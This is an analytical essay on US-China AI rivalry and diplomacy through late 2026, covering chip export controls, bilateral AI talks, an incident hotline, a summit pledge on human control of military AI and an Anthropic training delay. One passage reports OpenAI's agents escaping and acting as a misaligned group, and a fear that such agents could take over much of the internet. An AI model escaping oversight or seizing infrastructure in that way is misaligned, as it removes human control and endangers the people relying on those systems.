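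The H200 offers better evidence of whether Chinese companies or their government were refusing American chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for the following year. By November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Because the companies had wanted American chips, their government probably caused most of the change.

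### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

People who build AI in China have complained about the controls for years. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The Financial Times reported that in 2025 DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed and went back to Nvidia's. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated a less than 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. Developers who are behind have a reason to blame their suppliers, but they also have a reason to reassure investors, and Lin's low estimate went against that.

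The delay between American and Chinese models has stayed about the same, but it should have grown if the export controls had become more effective each year. Chinese companies had stocks of chips bought before the rules took effect, and could smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built its first reasoning model, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2022 rules and which Washington banned only a year later. DeepSeek's success is therefore evidence about how controls with a large loophole perform.

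Nobody can observe how China would have done with unlimited chips, and it might have caught up. The export controls probably stopped the gap from closing, but there is little sign that they have widened it.

### Whether they made China more self-reliant

China's national chip investment fund raised 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47 percent larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan, only 44 billion (about $6 billion) less than it did. This supports Feith's argument that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. But US policy may have contributed to the earlier growth too, because the 2019 round came a few months after the United States cut Huawei off from American suppliers.

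A chip industry also needs customers, and here the controls probably mattered more. Before 2022, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had little reason to buy slower Chinese chips when they could get Nvidia's. The controls made the American supply unreliable, and the Chinese government then pushed companies further toward Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic chips.

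Loosening the export controls has not reversed China's drive for self-sufficiency, and both sides of the American debate can explain why. David Sacks could say that the controls did lasting damage, because no Chinese planner will now rely on a supplier that Washington may cut off again. Feith could say that the drive never depended on the controls. The large H200 orders support Sacks on Chinese companies, which were ready to keep buying American chips, but they don't show what the Chinese government would have done without the controls.

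A country can make its own chips without taking more risks with AI. Since 2023, China has required developers to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, and it kept this rule as the United States tightened its chip controls. The assessments deal largely with political content, so they are weak evidence that China is cautious about losing control of AI. There is also no good evidence that the chip controls made Chinese developers more reckless.

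### Companies react faster than governments

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a rush among Chinese technology companies, and Baidu presented a rival chatbot within four months. In January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "we will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would bring them forward. This is one of the few cases in which someone in either country has said openly that a rival's move made them hurry.

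Altman was acting to protect his customers rather than his country, and neither government had to decide anything. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not affect this kind of reaction if it left release dates to companies.

### Talks from Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

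The two governments found it easier to agree on non-binding resolutions at the United Nations. In March 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology.

The most important early statement came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same pledge in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to follow. China did so six months later, and it is reasonable to give the American request some of the credit. But China gave up very little, since there is no sign that it planned to let a machine launch its missiles. The United States had asked for something its rival had no wish to refuse, as was the case with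 the arms-control steps that drew quick replies during the Cold War.

The talks then lapsed until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them. Officials first discussed AI in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement that the Securities Times carried. The setting matters because it put the subject, on the American side, with the Treasury, which was also bargaining over tariffs.

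### Amodei's plan and Beijing's reply

On 12 September 2026, during preparations for those talks, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan to slow AI down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that OpenAI's escaped agents had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

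His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
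3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wanted to gain a year or two for safety research before AI reached critical levels of ability, but he did not propose to stop training new models. The first step, letting evaluators into AI companies, would also help verify any agreement, because the evaluators could confirm that a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Americans would find them more convincing than Beijing would, because Beijing would have to trust evaluators whom an American company had let in.

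In the same essay, Amodei urged the US government to deny China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centers abroad. Two days later, China's commerce ministry said the essay was more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-run Global Times quoted three Chinese researchers, including Xiang Ligang, who said that Amodei accepted the need for cooperation with China while seeking to restrict its access to chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, also quoted, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

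Xiang's charge is accurate as a description. Amodei wrote that pacing could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Suppose the American lead is eight months, pacing gives up three of them, and tighter controls add six. The Americans would be building more carefully, but a Chinese official would see the lead grow to 11 months. A country that wanted to dominate China would gladly accept such a plan, so Beijing can learn very little from it about American intentions.

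Amodei still has a good reason to combine chip limits with pacing. A leader that slows down alone will eventually lose its lead, and few American politicians would accept that. The chip limits make pacing politically feasible in Washington, but they also make it unconvincing to Beijing.

The reply is weaker evidence about how China would respond to restraint without containment. The commerce ministry is responsible for chips, so it answered the part about chips, and it treated one executive's essay as American policy. The essay also did not stop the talks. The first exchange on AI took place about a week later, and on 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was willing to continue the dialogue, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. Beijing rejected a package that included containment, but it kept discussing incidents and risks with the United States while US containment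 continued.

### The Washington summit

American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before Xi arrived in Washington in late September, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. Trump and Xi then approved it, along with a regular dialogue on AI. The two governments described the result in nearly the same words, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes:

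| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the U.S.-China dialogue is not specifically about systems that exceed human abilities. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports a White House statement that both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's own text does not use it.

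Neither text limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

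The Americans proposed the channel and the Chinese agreed within days, so this counts as a matching step. It required little of either government, and both had reason to want it after the summer's incidents. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963 was also useful, but it did not limit how many missiles either side could build.

Xi sounded more worried about AI than Trump did. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If Xi's remarks reflect his real view, the American government needed more persuading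 of the danger that autumn than the Chinese government did. But a leader can call for human control without giving anything up, and Xi has not offered to slow Chinese developers.

### New limits on the way to Shenzhen

In October, officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be a result of the next summit, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

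But Washington then signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement on 16 November, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive" groups but said the two sides were still in touch about the summit, according to the China News Service.

The same day, as Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to American chips. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, explains that data centers abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their users. Companies also need additional licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department thinks chips sold there are more likely to reach unauthorized buyers. The rule took effect immediately.

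Amodei had asked for action on remote access two months earlier, but so had many members of Congress, and the House of Representatives had already passed a bill on it. His essay therefore deserves little of the credit. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's Treasury was thus drafting new limits on China's computing power while he was arranging talks with China about safety.

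China did not cancel the summit, which is some evidence that pressure and cooperation can coexist, at least over a few days. In earlier years, though, China sometimes took more than a week to respond to a chip rule. Analysts told CNA that the new curbs would test the thaw (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

### What the two sides agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In an interview the next day, Bessent described a more specific result, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He later said in the interview that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved.

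The first promise would require a person to take part whenever an armed drone chose a target, while the second would let a general order an offensive and leave every later decision to machines. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

The Chinese account is even vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the version from the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. That version does not mention guardrails or military decisions. China may have agreed to more than it published, as governments often do, but it is hard to hold a government to a promise that only the other side has described.

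Even so, Trump went from being reluctant to add guardrails in September to accepting some minimum ones in November. Chinese persuasion could have contributed, as could alarm at home about AI incidents or the wish for a successful summit. Neither government's account shows which of these mattered.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. When a reporter asked in October for a date, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman referred the question to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn. The talks were still due on 17 November. The leaders then discussed AI themselves, but neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate meeting of officials. The two governments may count the summit as the promised exchange. If so, the specialists who would have to compare testing methods may not have met.

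### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The company said it would use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research. This was the first time a leading American developer had publicly given up training time to pace AI development.

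The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates that the delay would directly postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or between a third and a half of a day for each week of waiting. The postponement is shorter than the delay, presumably in large part because other companies are still training.

For the same reason, Beijing has little to respond to. The American lead depends on whichever company is ahead, so a pause by one of several leading companies hardly changes how far China has to go to catch up. China also hears the same mixed message as in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for international coordination while "holding the line on export controls", and cites the danger that authoritarian states will build AI first as a reason not to stop. He welcomed the incident hotline.

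No Chinese response was visible in the first five days, but that is too soon to conclude anything. A Chinese company that had decided to test its next model for longer might not announce it, and might not know how much Anthropic's example had influenced the decision. Anthropic's delay could matter more in the United States. If OpenAI and Google matched it, Chinese officials would have a real American slowdown to assess for the first time.

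### Which moves drew an answer

| Move | What followed | Did the move cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| American chip rules, 2023 and 2024 | Chinese controls on minerals | Very probably |
| American permission to sell H20 and H200 chips | Chinese pressure not to buy them | Partly; Beijing already wanted its own chips |
| Suspension of the September 2025 rule | Suspension of rare-earth controls | Yes, as a bargain |
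| American pledge on nuclear weapons, 2022 | The same pledge from China in 2024 | Probably in part |
| DeepSeek's R1, 2025 | Earlier releases from OpenAI | Yes, by Altman's account |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Condemnation from the commerce ministry | Yes, mainly the part about chips |
| American proposal for an incident channel, 2026 | Chinese agreement | Yes, though both wanted it |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | The summit went ahead | Too early to judge |
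| Anthropic's delay | Nothing visible | Too early to judge |

The matching steps concern words, warnings and trade, and none of them slowed the development of AI. Neither government has yet offered to slow its own developers if the other does the same. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the new dialogue involves no commitment of that kind. When Bessent said in September that the Chinese would not pause, he was making a prediction, because Washington had not asked them whether they would.
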